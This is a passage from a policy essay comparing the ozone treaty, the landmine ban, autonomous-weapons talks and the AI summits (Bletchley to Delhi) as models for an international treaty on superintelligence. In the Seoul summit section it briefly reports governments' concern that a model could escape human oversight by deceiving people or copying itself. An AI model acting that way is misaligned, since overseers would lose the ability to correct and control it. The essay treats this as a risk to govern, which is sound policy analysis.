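More than 60 countries attended the final meeting in September 1987. They settled on a 50 per cent cut in CFCs by 1998, roughly halfway between the American and European positions. The first signatories included the United States, Japan and most of the European Community, as well as developing countries such as Egypt, Kenya and Mexico.

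The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* made the cut hard to cancel. It would happen automatically unless two thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two thirds of consumption, decided otherwise.

Entry into force also depended on consumption. The treaty would bind nobody until at least eleven members had ratified it and together accounted for two thirds of the world's CFC consumption in 1986. Both conditions were met in time for it to take effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date the text allowed, according to the copy on Qanoon, a legal website. Small countries could easily have supplied the eleven ratifications, but reaching two thirds of consumption in practice required the United States and much of Western Europe, so no early member had to cut its own use while the biggest users carried on.

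The parties could also tighten the limits quickly. The United Nations' *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone* explains that "adjustments" to the cuts bind every party without a new round of ratifications. An AI treaty could use the same procedure to revise its limit on training.

### Trade with countries outside the treaty

A country that stayed out could have made CFCs for everyone else. To prevent this, the drafters wrote a set of non-party measures into Article 4. The original version, UNEP's *Article 4*, works in stages:

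- Within one year of entry into force, members must stop importing the chemicals from non-parties.
- From 1993, developing countries in the treaty may not export the chemicals to non-parties.
- Members draw up a list of products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those too.
- Within five years, members decide whether they can also ban products made with the chemicals but not containing them.

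Members must also discourage exports of CFC technology to non-parties and must not subsidise new CFC plants in those countries. Experts judged the last of the import bans unworkable, and members never adopted it.

Article 4 also let members keep importing from a non-party if they found that it fully complied with the treaty's limits and reported its data. The trade measures therefore targeted free riders rather than all non-parties. A similar exemption in an AI treaty could cover Taiwan, which might be unable to join but could still keep to the limits.

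Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, considers the threat of a trade ban the main reason countries joined and complied. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he writes that members never had to carry out the threat. Outsiders believed it because members had a selfish reason to act on it. Without a ban, factories would have moved to countries outside the treaty, a problem economists call leakage, and members would have lost business without saving any ozone.

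But a threat to restrict trade leaves little direct evidence that it worked if nobody carries it out. Some countries may have joined because the science had persuaded them, or because CFCs were going out of use anyway. The best evidence comes from Russia, which was already a party when it warned in the 1990s that it would not meet its obligations. The other members hinted that they would restrict trade, and this was effective, according to Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons*. The same paper points out that the treaty's Article 4 may break world trade rules against discrimination, although no country had complained.

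### Bringing in China and India

Developing countries used few CFCs in 1987, but their use was growing. China and India argued that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had produced over 90 per cent of the CFCs and should not expect the rest to pay for the damage. Some countries also had less at stake. Sunstein notes that skin cancer from ozone loss mainly threatens people with light skin.

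The 1987 text gave developing countries a grace period. They could increase their use up to a set level for ten years, and then had to halve it over the next ten. This was not enough to persuade China or India to join. At a 1990 meeting in London, the parties agreed to phase out CFCs and set up a Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer ones for the cost of complying. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion to the fund by July 2007, according to Barrett.

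The fund and the trade threat depended on each other. Barrett argues that side payments alone change little, because somebody still has to make the rich countries pay. Threatening a poor country with sanctions for refusing an expense it had done little to cause would have looked unfair, but offering to cover the expense made the threat acceptable. China and India faced both at once, so their decisions do not show which mattered more.

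An AI treaty could copy the fund more easily than the grace period. Ten more years of modest CFC use did limited damage, but even a short exemption from an AI treaty could give a country enough time to build the kind of system the treaty is meant to prevent. Any grace period would have to allow only systems well below the danger level.

### Why treaties stay small: an illustrative example

Barrett's research explains why the trade rules made such a difference. No world government can force a state to join a treaty or stay in it, so a lasting treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

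Suppose 100 states can each cut their pollution at a cost of 3.5, and each state that does so gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. (The numbers are invented.) A state acting alone would pay 3.5 to get 1, so without a treaty no state acts. If all 100 act, each gets a net benefit of 100 − 3.5, or 96.5.

Some of the states could form a treaty whose members act only if they come out ahead. With four members, each gets 4 − 3.5, or 0.5. If one leaves, the other three would each get 3 − 3.5, or −0.5, by acting, so they stop, and the state that left gets 0 instead of the 0.5 it had as a member. A state outside the four-member treaty already gets 4 without acting and would get only 5 − 3.5, or 1.5, by joining, so the treaty stays at four members.

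The total benefit to all 100 states is then 386, about 4 per cent of the 9,650 they could have had. *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of Ruhr University Bochum lecture slides on one of Barrett's papers, gives the general rule that the stable size is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. Here that is 3.5 divided by 1, which gives four. All 100 states would stay in only if the cost were at least 99, and then each would gain at most 1. Barrett (1998) likewise concluded in *A Theory of International Co-operation* that a treaty with nearly every country in the world can enforce itself only when there is little to gain from it.

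According to the slides, people in experiments are less selfish than the model predicts, since many will contribute as long as others do. Governments may also be less selfish, but it would be risky to design a treaty that relies on this.

Now suppose an outsider loses 0.05 in trade for each treaty member. If *m* other states are members, joining is worth *m* + 1 − 3.5, and staying out is worth *m* − 0.05*m*. Joining is better when 0.05*m* is more than 2.5, so when more than 50 other states have joined.

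| Other members | Value of joining | Value of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 40 | 37.5 | 38 |
| 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| 60 | 57.5 | 57 |
| 99 | 96.5 | 94.05 |

With fewer than 50 members, each state prefers to stay out, so the treaty remains small and it is difficult to get from four members to 51. Above 50, each new member makes membership more attractive to the rest, until all 100 states have joined.

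A minimum participation clause solves this. If the treaty binds nobody until 52 states have ratified it, a state loses nothing by ratifying early. When the treaty takes effect, each member has 51 partners and gets 48.5, compared with the 48.45 it would get outside. A threshold of 30 would be too low, because each member would get 26.5 but could get 27.55 by leaving.

The example makes joining look more attractive than it does in Barrett's version, where members also lose the trade they refuse to do with outsiders. If members lose 0.05 for each outsider, a country gains by joining only when at least 75 others are in. Trade bans are therefore hardest to use when the group is small and most of its trade is with outsiders. Real countries also differ in size, which is why Montreal's clause counted consumption as well as ratifications.

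### A clause without a threat

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases, had a similar clause but no trade measures. It needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries that produced 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify, the treaty could not take effect without most of the other large emitters. Canada and Japan used this to obtain generous credit for carbon that their forests absorb. Kyoto had already given Russia more emission rights than it needed, and the treaty entered into force in 2005 after Russia ratified it. Barrett concludes that the clause did little to change countries' behaviour.

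The Kyoto Protocol's entry-into-force clause gave bargaining power to every state whose ratification the treaty needed. If an AI treaty could not take effect without the United States and China, each could likewise demand weaker limits in exchange for ratifying, unless the other members could threaten to restrict its trade.

### Climate clubs

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a broader version of the trade threat. Members of his "climate club" would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a tariff on all imports from countries outside the club, whether or not those goods caused much pollution. He tested target prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne, with tariffs of up to 10 per cent. Barrett and Dannenberg (2018), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, summarise his finding that a club might achieve full, partial or no cooperation, depending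 on the tariff and on how much harm carbon does.

Tariffs on countries that stay out of an AI treaty are appealing because a group of middle powers could impose them on ordinary goods even if it controlled no chips. But the more a treaty requires of a country, the larger the penalty for staying out has to be. A country that expects superintelligence to transform its economy would not give it up to avoid a 10 per cent tariff.

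Barrett also argues that broad trade penalties become less believable as they grow more severe, because they hurt the countries that impose them too. He adds that if the target thinks the treaty is unfair, it may retaliate and start a trade war. He also warns that governments that expect a treaty to punish them will try to weaken its terms first. He would prefer separate agreements on particular gases and industries, each with its own means of enforcement.

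In *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (2022), Barrett and Dannenberg find that even in the best case, countries cannot be sure of reaching the good outcome if each decides separately whether to tie trade to climate policy, because each needs to know that enough others will do the same. That is a reason to put trade measures in the treaty itself, as the ozone negotiators did.

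Economists have also looked for ways to reward members instead of punishing outsiders. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes a fund that repays members according to how much they cut emissions, which its developers argue gives countries a reason to join, comply and stay. The evidence for all such clubs is thin. *Trade Effects of Environmental Agreements* reports that researchers often treat them as a promising theory without real examples, although many existing treaties contain trade provisions that might have a similar effect.

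### What could take the place of CFCs

For AI, the closest equivalents to the traded chemicals are chips, rented computing power and the models themselves.

| | Who controls supply | How members could withhold it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Designers in the US, manufacturers in Taiwan, and suppliers in the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan | Refuse export licences | Smuggling, chips already sold, and Chinese production |
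| Cloud access | Mostly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with Chinese firms at home | Order providers to close accounts | Customers can rent through intermediaries |
| Models | Developers, mostly in the US and China | Block foreign users | Nobody can recall a model whose weights are public |

Chips are the closest equivalent to CFCs, and one of the draft treaties on superintelligence would deny them to non-members. As with CFCs, members would have their own reason to enforce the ban. If a treaty capped training runs but its members kept selling chips to everyone, developers could move their largest runs to countries outside it. The ban would also have to cover cloud access, because non-members could otherwise rent the use of chips in member countries.

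Banning imports of models trained outside an AI treaty would resemble the ban on goods made with CFCs, which the ozone treaty's members abandoned. Customs officers could not tell from a circuit board whether somebody had cleaned it with CFC-113, and a regulator cannot easily tell from a model's answers how large a training run produced it.

The threat is much stronger if the United States is a member. Without it, members would have to threaten the United States itself by withholding Dutch machines or Taiwanese manufacturing. Those suppliers rely on American customers and, in several cases, on American military protection, so Washington might reasonably doubt that they would follow through. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so members could not threaten China with the loss of chips it is already denied. They could instead offer to relax the controls if China joins and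 accepts inspection, which would make chips a side payment.

### Why ozone was easier

The ozone treaty had advantages that an AI agreement lacks. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists a harm that was easy to explain, scientific agreement on the cause, reasonable substitutes for CFCs, and benefits that exceeded costs for most countries. Barrett adds that the companies making CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed.

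When the first governments signed the ozone treaty in 1987, scientists agreed less about ozone loss than people now tend to assume. NASA's Ozone Trends Panel did not confirm that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole until 1988. An advocate can fairly tell a leader that governments signed without waiting for certainty. But those governments had a tested theory, measurements over Antarctica and a major international assessment from 1986, and scientists have nothing comparable for loss of control over superintelligence.

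They also don't know at what point AI would become dangerous. According to the Ruhr slides, if everyone knows where disaster begins, each state has a selfish reason to stay on the safe side as long as the others do. If nobody knows, each may be tempted to go a little further, and the group must again rely on goodwill. Barrett and Dannenberg ran an experiment on this, which Inside Climate News describes in *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Players set a common target and pledged contributions to a shared pot, knowing only roughly how much it would take to avert a catastrophe. Barrett's 2016 slides report that players pledged less than their targets and contributed less than they pledged.

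The greatest difference from the ozone case may be the lack of a substitute. Buyers of refrigerators did not care which gas was inside. Specialised AI could do many of the jobs that companies hope a superintelligence will do, but nobody can promise investors that it would be worth as much. Chipmakers might profit from selling chips with built-in monitoring if a treaty required them, though they would also sell fewer chips to the largest AI companies. DuPont supported the ozone treaty once it saw that it could profit from selling substitutes. AI companies and their suppliers would need to see a similar opportunity, or governments would have to impose the limits against their opposition.

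## Landmines and autonomous weapons: going ahead without the great powers

The ozone treaty had United States support from the start and a threat of trade restrictions against countries that stayed out, but the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 had neither. Canada and a group of mostly small and middle-sized countries negotiated it in about a year, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined. Some campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons now want governments to take the same approach.

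Talks on both landmines and autonomous weapons began in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework convention whose protocols restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike civilians and soldiers alike. The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Military powers are willing to negotiate there because nobody can outvote them.

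### How Canada went round the forum

Antipersonnel mines explode when somebody steps on or touches them, often years after a war has ended. In 1992 six aid and human rights groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines to get rid of them altogether.

The CCW's members finished revising their protocol on mines in May 1996. The new version let armies keep using mines as long as metal detectors could find them and any laid outside fenced and guarded areas would disarm themselves. Countries could put off these changes for nine years. By then, around forty governments wanted a complete ban, but under the consensus rule they could get only what Russia, China, India and Pakistan would also accept.

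That October Canada invited governments that supported a ban to Ottawa, and let each decide for itself whether it belonged. Fifty endorsed a declaration in favour of a ban, and 24 others attended as observers. On the last day Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, invited everyone to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet written. His deadline left reluctant governments little time to slow the work, and it did not depend on any particular country taking part.

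Canada shared the work with a core group that included Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland. Austria wrote the first drafts, and Norway hosted the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997. Only governments that had endorsed the aim of a ban could take part fully, and a two-thirds majority could settle disputes, so no single state could block the text.

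Campaigners attended the negotiations in Oslo and lobbied ministers at home, often alongside people who had lost limbs to mines. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose surgeons had treated such people for years, made a military argument as well as a humanitarian one. Its 1996 study of 26 conflicts concluded that mines had seldom made much difference to the outcome and that their limited value did not justify the harm. Serving and retired officers endorsed the study, so a minister who wanted a ban could answer the generals on military grounds.

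The United States joined the process two weeks before the Oslo conference and asked for exceptions. It wanted to keep its mines in South Korea and the antipersonnel mines it packs with antitank mines. It also wanted a nine-year delay and the right to withdraw during a war. The other governments refused, and the Americans gave up the day before the conference adopted the treaty.

Accepting the exceptions might have brought in the United States, the strongest military power, although President Clinton would still have needed the votes of 67 senators. It would also have encouraged other governments to ask for exceptions for their own borders. The treaty would then have allowed some countries to use these mines, and it is much harder to build a stigma against a weapon that some countries may use than against one that is forbidden to all.

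In December 1997, 122 countries, including Britain, France and Germany, signed the landmine ban treaty in Ottawa. It needed ratification by any forty countries to enter into force, which it did on 1 March 1999 (International Campaign to Ban Landmines, *Landmine Monitor 2025*, 2025).

### What changed for states that stayed out

The treaty has 162 parties, and 94 of them have together destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). For the treaty to be universal, about 32 more countries would have to join, and the few that recently left would have to rejoin. Supporters say the treaty has also restrained countries outside it by making mines disreputable.

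The record of mine use gives them some support. About 35 states are now outside the treaty, and Human Rights Watch names only four of them that recently laid antipersonnel mines: Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia. The United States barely used these mines after the 1991 Gulf War. But most of the other states outside the treaty have not been fighting the kind of war in which armies lay mines. When India and Pakistan came close to war in 2001 and 2002, both mined their border on a huge scale.

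The decline in trade is harder to credit to the treaty, because the United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in October 1992, five years before any country signed. It kept to this until late 2024, when it announced two transfers to Ukraine, contradicting a policy President Biden had adopted two years earlier. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines also found Iran advertising mines for export. The Trump administration has since reversed limits on American use, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*. Images suggest that American aircraft may have scattered mines in Iran in March 2026, though these were antivehicle mines, which the treaty does not ban.

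A UN report of June 2026 estimates that states still hold millions of antipersonnel mines, and some countries with considerable stocks are outside the treaty (summarised in DevelopmentAid, *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence*, 2026). Fifteen non-members make mines or keep the option to do so, up from twelve a year earlier.

Votes at the United Nations make the norm look stronger than it is. In December 2024, 173 states voted for the annual resolution in support of the treaty, 14 abstained, and only Russia voted against. Myanmar has voted in favour every year since 2022 while its army has laid more and more mines. But more than a dozen countries joined the treaty after several years of voting for the resolution.

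Daily deaths and injuries from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 25 in 1999 to about nine in 2013, then rose to 19 in 2025. Half of the 6,929 casualties recorded in 2025 were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which belongs to the treaty. Most of the ban's benefit has therefore come from its members destroying their stocks and clearing their land. It has had less effect on non-members, and has tended not to restrain those that badly wanted mines.

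Leaving the CCW also had disadvantages. Egypt and Iran still cite the ban treaty's origin outside the UN as a concern. The 1996 protocol, though weak, applies to the United States, Russia, India and Pakistan, which have not joined the ban treaty. But the protocol has not kept Russia from using at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine.

### The members that left

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They said the military threat to NATO countries next to Russia and Belarus had grown and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland announced two weeks later that it also planned to leave. The five withdrawals, the first in the treaty's history, took effect between 27 December 2025 and 20 February 2026.

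Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and its officials have talked of exporting some to allies, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Finland joined the Mine Ban Treaty only in 2012 and then destroyed about a million mines. It plans to start producing a million new ones in 2028.

These countries probably withdrew because they fear Russia, which never joined the treaty, but their own armies had not been asking for mines. In January 2024 the head of Latvia's armed forces said that "far more efficient and modern weapon systems" were available. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could defend itself without withdrawing. The Finnish forces had said in 2022 that they did not consider mines a critical capability. The International Campaign to Ban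 Landmines, which collected these statements, wants to show that the withdrawals were unnecessary. Still, the statements suggest that the governments acted as much from a political need to look ready for war as from a military need for mines. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty and criticised the withdrawals.

Ukraine could not leave, because the treaty does not let a country withdraw while it is at war. Instead, Ukraine told the United Nations in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. It argued that Russia's invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances, which can release a state from some treaties. The campaign replies that the treaty bans mines "under any circumstances" and allows no suspension. That is the better reading of the text, but Ukraine has kept making mines and dropping them from drones.

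The other members did little about any of this. At least 22 of them expressed deep concern, and campaigners delivered a petition with more than 80,000 signatures. The treaty has no trade measures that members could have used against the states that left, and few governments would have wanted to punish countries that felt threatened by Russia.

This is a bad sign for an AI treaty without the United States or China. The five countries gave up a cheap weapon that their generals thought they could do without, and they still left the treaty when they became frightened. A country that gave up advanced AI would be giving up much more. If it came to believe that a rival outside the treaty was close to a decisive advantage, it would have a stronger reason to leave, and a six-month notice period like the Mine Ban Treaty's would not delay it for long.

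### Autonomous weapons and the word "negotiate"

An autonomous weapon selects a target and attacks it without a person approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed such weapons since 2014.

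In October 2023 Guterres and the president of the ICRC called for a legal instrument by 2026. The CCW's member states instead told a group of government experts to meet for ten days a year and report by consensus to a review conference in November 2026. Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that this committed the forum to low ambition for three years.

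Support for a treaty grew all the same. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). A year later the number was 76, including 70 CCW parties with a vote, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). On 4 September 2026 the experts agreed on a list of elements for an instrument, without saying whether the instrument would be binding.

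Before the review conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it launch negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Mexico had belonged to the landmine core group. A clear majority supported the idea of a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted one within a year. But Russia held up the agenda on the first day, reportedly because it objected to observers such as the European Union and campaign groups (Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*).

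The majority then made small concessions on the wording, one after another. The fullest account is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty.

| When | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
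| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", its legal force undecided |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The conference adopted the last version on 21 November, with 2028 as the deadline. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. The majority made each concession to win over Russia and the United States, but the final text lets either of them veto binding rules later.

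Reports differ on how to divide the blame. Løvold holds both powers responsible. Diplomats quoted in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays The Guardian's reporting, said that Russia deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans looked for wording everyone could accept but were reluctant to commit to a binding treaty. Africanews also lists Israel as an opponent. The position of several other arms makers is unclear. Antena 3 says that European and NATO states, China and Iran were willing to consider a protocol, but it also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. Some governments may have found it convenient to let Russia refuse, which the consensus rule makes easy because nobody has to vote.

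Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. Tired negotiators told NPR (*Killer robots*, 2026) that it was better than nothing and showed that the UN process could still function. Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, said the next two years would clarify which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, pointed out that states had agreed to keep talking for a fourteenth year.

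Russia did agree to work on an instrument, and a later American or Russian government could accept a binding one, so the optimists have some grounds for hope. But the experts had already spent three years on the elements of such an instrument, and two more years of the same work seem unlikely to add much unless one of the powers changes its position.

### Would another forum do better?

States have negotiated outside the CCW before. After it failed to ban cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, Norway led separate talks that produced a ban in 2008. In 2017 the UN General Assembly hosted negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers stayed away and have not joined the treaty.

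Løvold thinks states serious about limiting AI weapons will now have to go elsewhere. That summer, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had already said that starting negotiations mattered more than where they took place. The General Assembly is one possibility, since it votes by majority. In December 2024, 166 states supported a resolution there to hold consultations on these weapons.

A move out of the CCW before 2028 still seems less likely than not. The new mandate gives cautious governments a reason to wait, and Nakamitsu wants them to start work under it at once. The 42 states declared in 2025 that they were ready to negotiate "within the CCW", and some of them may not follow the others out of it. A new process would also need a foreign minister who, like Axworthy, is prepared to set a date and annoy allies. If the CCW has produced nothing by 2028, more governments will probably be willing to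 try.

Willing states could write a stronger text if they negotiated alone. It could, for example, ban autonomous weapons that target people, which Stop Killer Robots wants and the CCW's experts were not discussing. Such a treaty would bind its members and might make companies and allies more careful. But it would not bind Russia, the United States or Israel, and some other countries that make these weapons might stay out too.

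A treaty on autonomous weapons would also have a harder time creating a stigma than the landmine treaty did. Mines and their victims are easy to recognise, but a software change can turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous one, and Anews notes that public information often does not show how far a human was involved in an attack. In 1996 the ICRC could also tell generals that mines were of little use. It could not make that case about autonomous weapons, because armies are investing in them in the expectation that they will win battles.

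### What carries over to advanced AI

The Mine Ban Treaty shows that governments can write a strong treaty quickly if they choose a forum without a veto, set a deadline, and admit only states that accept the treaty's aim. Governments negotiating an AI treaty could do the same. They should agree on the voting rule first, because most states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) supported a mandate to negotiate on autonomous weapons, but its consensus rule let a few states block it.

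How much a treaty can achieve without the great powers depends on which countries cause the harm. If 160 countries ban mines, the world has fewer minefields whatever Russia does, because each country that stops laying them makes its own fields safer. A ban on superintelligence without the United States and China would reduce the danger very little, because hardly any other country could build it.

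Stigma has mostly restrained the use of weapons rather than their possession. The United States stored millions of mines for decades and rarely laid them, and that restraint made civilians safer. But building superintelligence may itself be the dangerous step, and a company could do that inside a data centre long before the public had anything to condemn.

A group of willing states could achieve more with a ban on particular uses of AI, such as designing biological weapons or attacking hospitals' computers. Many countries have people able to misuse AI in these ways, so each new member would reduce the danger somewhat, as with landmines. States that hadn't joined could also be ashamed to violate the ban.

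Stigma can also affect private companies in countries that have not signed. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped producing them in 2016, although the United States never joined the ban. Investors had been under pressure to sell their shares, and orders were falling. AI companies also depend on investors, and on a small number of researchers who can easily find other work. But cluster bombs were a minor product for Textron, whereas the most capable models are the whole business of a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, so stigma alone is unlikely to make such a company stop developing them.

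Middle powers that want to influence the two countries able to build superintelligence would therefore need leverage the landmine core group never had, such as control over the supply of chips.

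## AI summit declarations and the Council of Europe convention

Hosts of the AI summits that began in 2023 have mostly accepted weaker declarations to get more governments to sign, whereas the governments that wrote the Mine Ban Treaty refused to weaken it to bring in the United States. The summit declarations require little of the governments that sign them. The only AI treaty since the summits began comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. Its drafters also made concessions to win signatures, but the treaty still isn't binding on anyone two years after it opened for signature.

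### How Bletchley got both powers

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China but not Russia. These governments recognised the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable AI models. They attributed part of the danger to problems of control.

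They promised much less than this language might suggest, and nothing that required a government to change its laws. They agreed to study the risks together, support a network of researchers, draw up their own national policies and meet again in 2024. They would act only "as appropriate", and could classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

China attended because Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, had invited it against the advice of some members of his own party. It sent a vice-minister of science and technology. The declaration's wording probably made it easier for both the United States and China to sign. The United States could point to the passage on "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, and China to those on developing countries and existing international forums.

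Britain also kept the most sensitive subject for a smaller group. On the second day, leaders of ten countries and the EU met AI companies to discuss testing new models for dangers to national security and safety. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the United States among those countries, but not China. Britain therefore got a broad statement from the larger group and a more practical one from the smaller group, but China, which has the second-largest AI industry, took no part in the discussion that most directly concerned developers.

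### Seoul adds detail and loses China

Ten countries and the EU adopted a leaders' declaration at the AI summit that South Korea and Britain hosted in May 2024. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a more detailed statement. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign the statement.

The ministers replaced the word "catastrophic" with "severe", but were more specific about what might go wrong. A model might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. They agreed to work on thresholds beyond which such risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, and to develop proposals before the next summit, in France.

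Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, made a separate promise in Seoul. Each would set its own risk thresholds and would not develop or release a model whose risks it could not keep below them. The promise was voluntary, but no government or company had promised as much at Bletchley.

China may have stayed out because the text had become more demanding, although the ministers' statement was no more binding than the Bletchley declaration. China's relations with the United States could explain the decision just as well.

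### Why the United States and Britain declined in Paris

France held the third summit in February 2025, after Donald Trump had returned to the presidency. The United States and Britain did not endorse the declaration, which had about 60 signatories, including China, India, Japan, Canada and Australia, according to eWeek.

The text called for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" and sustainable for people and the planet. It praised the two earlier summits and noted the companies' promises, but did not mention catastrophic risk or the thresholds that ministers had said they would propose.

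The declaration would not have legally bound either country. The Americans objected to its direction. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports that they warned regulation could hold back innovation. In his speech, Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation and criticized the Chinese delegation, according to Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*.

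Britain told reporters that it would only sign what was in its national interest. A government spokesperson added that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with the harder questions about national security. Critics suspected that Britain was simply following the United States. If Britain's explanation was sincere, it refused because the text was too vague, while the United States refused because it leaned towards regulation. Weakening a text to please one reluctant state can therefore lose the host another.

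### Delhi and the clause that was already there

India held the fourth summit in February 2026, and this time the United States, Britain and China all signed the declaration. On 20 February the Indian technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that more than 70 countries had signed and that he expected the number to pass 80, according to ThePrint's *All major countries signed India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). The total was 88 a day later, according to *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) on the state broadcaster's News On AIR.

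Many news reports said 88 countries had joined the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, but that figure included international organisations. Khaleej Times counted 86 countries. The other two were presumably the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency, since both are on the official list. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 90 countries and the two organisations.

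Some reports attribute the late increase in signatures to a concession on content. They say that twelve countries, including the United States, were refusing to sign on Friday, and that the hosts persuaded them by specifying that the guidelines were "voluntary and non-binding". This account appears in *El mundo se da la mano para establecer límites* (2026), from Ecuador's Expreso, and in Euractiv Romania's *88 de țări au semnat cel mai mare acord diplomatic din istorie* (2026), which takes it from the Spanish news agency EFE.

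Official documents contradict this account. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated 10 February, already contains the phrase "voluntary and non-binding" and matches the final text except for small spelling and grammar corrections and the list of countries, which was still blank. The Council sent the same text to its delegations again on 13 February, ready for the European Commission to endorse. Vaishnaw also said on the Friday that all the major countries had already signed, and his government said the day's delay was to collect as many signatures as possible.

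The number of signatories rose from just over 70 to 88 in about a day, but a last-minute clause cannot have been the reason. India may still have made the trade earlier. The draft of 10 February was marked as revised, and its drafters could have softened a previous version to suit the Americans.

The governments committed to very little in the Delhi declaration. They "take note" of a charter on access to AI and of several voluntary projects, and they "recognize" the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of shared safety tools. On the dangers of AI, they agreed that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", and they endorsed "industry-led voluntary measures". The official text does not require human oversight of decisions in courts, hospitals or banks, although Expreso reports that it does.

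*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies made two promises of their own in Delhi: to publish anonymous statistics on how people use their systems, and to improve testing in languages that developers have neglected. Neither promise addresses loss of control. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people had discussed that risk in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that it was missing from the official outcome.

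### What the United States would sign

Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said on the Friday of the Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI," but the United States still signed the declaration. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the US government may be open to voluntary cooperation while rejecting binding rules and new international bodies.

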